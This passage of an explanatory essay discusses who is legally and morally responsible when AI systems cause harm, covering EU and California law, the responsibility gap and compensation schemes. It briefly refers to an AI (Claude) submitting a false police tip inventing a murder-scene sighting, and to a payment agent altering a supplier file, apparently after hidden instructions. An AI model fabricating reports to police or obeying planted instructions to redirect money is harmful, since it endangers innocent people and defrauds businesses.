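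These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety rules already cover, which would probably include prescribing software that counts as a medical device. Paying invoices and buying shoes aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

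The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm caused by defective products, which the AI Act does not. It expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology is too complex for the injured person to prove one. The company remains responsible for defects in its later updates and can't limit its liability by contract, so a $200 cap would be void.

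This would considerably improve the heart-failure patient's position, although the company could argue that its system worked as designed. He would reply that a system that renews this drug without a potassium result isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. The clinic would get nothing, because the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

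Since 1 January 2026, California law has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that their system didn't cause it or that somebody else was partly at fault. The law blocks the argument that Air Canada seemed to make, but an injured person must still prove the rest of the case.

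### Whether anybody can fairly be blamed

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. It is fair to blame people only for what they could foresee and control. The makers of a learning machine can't predict everything it will do, and its users can't control it from moment to moment. The machine can't be blamed either, because it doesn't understand what it did and punishing it would achieve nothing. So there may be harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

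The false police tip from the previous section seems to fit. Nobody at Anthropic told Claude to invent a sighting near a murder scene, and probably nobody expected it to.

The reply is that people can have a duty to guard against mistakes even when they can't predict the exact one. A dog's owner can know that it needs a lead without knowing whom it will bite. Similarly, Anthropic could have blocked form submissions without imagining this particular tip.

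Sarangi and Datta assign such duties according to who controls a risk, what each party claimed about the system and whether it could have prevented the harm. Developers answer for defective designs, misleading claims and unsafe updates. Hospitals answer for choosing, staffing and monitoring the system, and should name an owner for it. Clinicians answer only for judgements they were realistically equipped to make. In the payment example, whoever let the agent edit the supplier file is clearly responsible by these criteria.

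The last condition matters because a hospital could otherwise use assigned duties to shift blame. It could write "the physician is responsible for every renewal" into its policy and then give that physician 400 cases a day, too many to carry out that duty. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

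Some harms will remain even if everyone meets reasonable duties. A drug may interact with an undiagnosed condition that no test would have shown. Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame in such a case, and disciplining someone anyway would be unjust. The responsibility gap is therefore a strong argument against some punishments, but it is a weak argument against compensation, because the law can decide who pays the patient's hospital bill without deciding who is to blame.

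### Who should pay

One option is *strict developer liability*, under which a developer pays for harm its system causes even if the developer was careful. This suits the renewal because Doctronic knows how its system works, can improve it and can spread the cost over all its patients, whereas the patient can do almost nothing to make it safer. He would still have to prove that the renewal caused his irregular heartbeat, which heart failure can cause by itself. American courts are only beginning to treat AI as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over Character.AI's chatbot proceed, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

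Strict developer liability suits the payment case less well, because the clinic decided to let the agent edit the supplier file. If the vendor had to refund every fraudulent payment, the clinic would have less reason to restrict the agent, and more careful customers would pay for the clinic's mistakes through higher prices. The vendor should pay if its software offered no way to withdraw that permission, or if it advertised protection against hidden instructions and the protection didn't work.

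*Deployer liability* makes whoever deploys the agent bear the loss. This is a sensible starting point for the payment, because the clinic sets the agent's permissions and knows its suppliers. It also helps a patient whose hospital uses another company's agent, since he can claim against the hospital, which can then try to recover the money from the developer. But a small clinic may be unable to recover anything if the vendor's contract limits damages to a month's fees. In Utah, the choice between deployer and developer liability makes little difference to the patient, because Doctronic both developed the service and runs it.

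Under *no-fault compensation*, a fund pays injured people without requiring proof of carelessness or a defect. The United States has such a fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against. A fund for AI prescribing would help the heart-failure patient sooner than a lawsuit would, and it would cover harms that were nobody's fault.

The levy might also show that the service is underpriced. If one renewal in 10,000 caused serious harm and the average loss was $100,000, the fund would need $10 from each renewal, but Doctronic charges only $4. The levy would fall to $4 if the rate were one in 25,000, but by the rule of three, showing that the rate was that low would take 75,000 renewals without serious harm. A flat levy would also charge careful and careless companies the same, so the levy should rise with each company's record of harm.

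A compensation fund makes little sense for the clinic's payment. Businesses can already insure against fraud, and a fund that refunded every payment reported as fraud would attract false claims from people who had sent the money to themselves.

For prescriptions, the strongest arrangement is to make the company that runs the service strictly liable to the patient, require it to carry enough insurance, and forbid it to limit that liability in its terms. The company could then recover part of the money from a hospital, a doctor or the maker of the underlying model if one of them was at fault. For payments between businesses, the firm that deploys the agent should bear the loss unless the vendor's product was defective or its claims were false. Under either rule, a company with good insurance may find it cheaper to keep paying claims than to fix the system, so a regulator still needs the power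 to stop the service.
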